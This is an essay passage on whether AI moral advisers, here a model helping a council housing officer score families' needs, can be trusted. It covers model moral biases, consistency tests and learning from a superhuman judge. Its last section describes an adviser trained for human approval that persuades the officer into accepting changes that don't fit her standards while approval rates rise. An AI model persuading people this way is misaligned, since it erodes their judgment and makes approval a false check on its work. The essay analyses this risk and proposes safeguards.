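A council that doesn't choose its model's moral standards still gets whatever standards the model has. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study of more than 10,000 quarrels posted on Reddit, in which Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2% of cases and Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 86.9%. Claude also gave highly consistent answers when asked again, so consistency doesn't show that a model's standards match anyone else's. These are old models, but a council that bought one rather than the other would have chosen a moral outlook, perhaps without knowing it. *MoReBench* likewise found that models lean towards particular theories, such as Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, possibly as a side effect of how developers train them.

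Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, suggest checking a model before anyone settles which standards it should have. Whatever the standards are, they argue, its behaviour should meet four conditions:

1. Its verdict doesn't change when someone rewords the case.
2. As one harm gets steadily worse, its verdict may change once but does not swing back and forth.
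3. It doesn't decide as if by tossing a coin.
4. It never picks an option when everyone affected prefers another and the authorities permit that other one.

One study tested nine leading models as agents in three invented jobs. In one job, the agent monitors a chemical plant with a growing leak and has orders to wait for legal review. No model met the conditions in all three jobs. At one level of harm, rewording alone changed the rate of a given verdict by up to 99 percentage points.

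The first two conditions are close to what the officer would ask for. A family's score shouldn't fall because its damp got worse. She might reject the third, since she could reasonably draw lots between two families who need a flat equally. A model could also meet the first three conditions even if its moral standards were appalling. Street's ideally coherent Caligula would approve of torture however the question was worded and however much the pain increased. Only the fourth condition would sometimes restrain him, because it takes account of what other people want. Libert and colleagues accept the general point and describe their conditions as a minimum that leaves the moral content open.

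The user's standards are the natural choice for a private adviser, such as the one that tells a man where to put his empty cup. But the officer allocates the council's flats, and families she has never met must live with her scores, so the public has a claim to set the standards, which it does through councillors and the law. If she disagrees with the council's scheme, a model that holds her to it isn't correcting her by her own view of need. The correction could still be self-endorsed if she thinks officers should follow the scheme while they work for the council, just as many people think they should follow a rule they dislike.

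A further problem with fitting a model to the public's opinions is that the model may exaggerate them. MINT Lab reports that in tests with driverless-car dilemmas, GPT-4 turned people's moderate preferences into nearly absolute ones. The difference that a feature made to someone's chance of being spared was about 0.6 for people and over 0.9 for GPT-4. In a choice between two options, that means people favoured one about 80% of the time and GPT-4 favoured it over 95% of the time.

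For one person who is torn, moving from 80% to 95% could be a correction, for the same reason that the majority of five tries comes closer to her considered verdict than a single try. But suppose that 80 people always choose one option and 20 always choose the other, and none of them ever slips. A model that chose the majority's option 95% of the time would overrule most of the minority without removing any noise, and the minority would have no reason of their own to call that an improvement. The average of the public's answers is the same in both situations, so a council would have to question the same people repeatedly to know which situation it faced.

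### Learning from a better judge

Some people hope AI judges will do much more than faithfully apply the standards we already have. In other fields, machines have found ideas that people lacked, and a superhuman system might find moral concepts that we lack. Someone who expects this will think the last row of the table matters more than all the others together.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, draws an analogy with computers that play games. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people credited brute calculation and rules that humans had supplied. When AlphaGo beat the best Go players, professionals began to study and adopt its moves, and many people said that it understood the game more deeply than they did. Lu argues that we might similarly be right to credit an AI system with an ethics of its own if it developed its own moral principles, applied them to new cases and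 revised them, and if people could learn from it. Lu thinks that present language models don't qualify, because they can't work out for themselves which principles to follow.

The example of Go supports a more modest hope than it seems to, because professionals already wanted to win and adopted AlphaGo's moves when they saw that those moves won games. AlphaGo changed which moves they considered good, but not their goal. A player who adopted its openings was making a self-endorsed correction, even though no human could have suggested it.

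A moral system could help in the same way. Suppose the model finds that some families describe their homes as "fine, really" out of pride, and that the officer has always scored those homes as if they were fine. It proposes the concept of understated need and a way to detect it. The concept is new to her, but she sees at once why it matters, because she has been trying to measure need all along. Such changes could be large and still belong to the part of better judgment that every metaethical view can accept.

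A realist may say that the most valuable moral discoveries would be ones we could not recognise by our own standards. The slaveholder whose standards gave him no reason to change had the most to learn. If we were in his position, a superhuman judge might be right about something we would reject after every argument, and it is hard to say what would then justify following it. The judge's record would give us only limited support, because we can check it only in cases that our own standards settle. A good accountant's record gives us more reason to trust their sums than their views on what the money should be for. Similarly, a record of catching slips gives us more reason to trust that a judge applies standards well than that it has the right standards.

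A realist who thinks that careful reasoning leads towards moral truth might still take that record as a reason to follow the machine further, but an error theorist would not. So the two could agree on every correction that the officer recognises as her own and disagree completely about whether to follow the machine beyond them.

### Agreement that the adviser has produced

This boundary depends on what the officer recognises, so a good enough adviser could move it by changing her mind. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* warned, when chatbots were still new, that ordinary people might treat them as generally intelligent and ask them moral questions. May says that in recent studies many people preferred an AI's moral reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. He objects to researchers who call this moral expertise,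 because their preference shows only that the advice sounds plausible.

Suppose half of the changes the model proposes to the officer's scores fit her standards. At first it shows her only the page it thinks she missed. She accepts 90% of the changes that fit and 10% of those that don't. She therefore accepts half of all its proposals, and 90% of the accepted changes are genuine corrections.

The supplier then improves the model so that it writes two polished paragraphs in support of each change. She now accepts 98% of the changes that fit and 80% of those that don't. The supplier can report that officers endorse 89% of the model's corrections, up from 50%. But now only 55% of the changes she accepts fit her standards. As the model gets better at persuading her, its approval rate rises but becomes weaker evidence that its changes fit those standards.

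Nobody at the company needs to intend this. Lu describes a common training method in which human raters mark a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. A model trained to win approval will tend to win it whether or not it has found a mistake, so its users' approval is a poor check on its advice.

The officer should listen to arguments, since an argument may be the only way to show her that two of her judgments conflict. But, like the surgeon with her model, she should record her own verdict before she reads the adviser's case. A second copy of the model could then argue the other side. Some weeks later, someone other than the supplier should ask her which changes she still stands by.

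Persuasion is a special problem for Street's constructivist. A realist can say that a clever adviser has talked the officer out of a correct judgment. On Street's view, the officer's own values determine what she has reason to do, so an adviser that changed those values deeply enough would make its advice correct by persuading her to take it. The constructivist can reply that the officer's earlier values gave her reason to resist the change, but once she has lost those values, they no longer determine what she has reason to do.

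The council can avoid this for self-endorsed corrections by deciding in advance whose standards count and from what date. Before anyone switches the model on, the officer could score fifty files on several rested mornings and write down what she thinks matters in them. She may later change some of those scores for good reasons. But if she can't explain a change from the files or her notes, the supplier shouldn't count it as a mistake that its model corrected.
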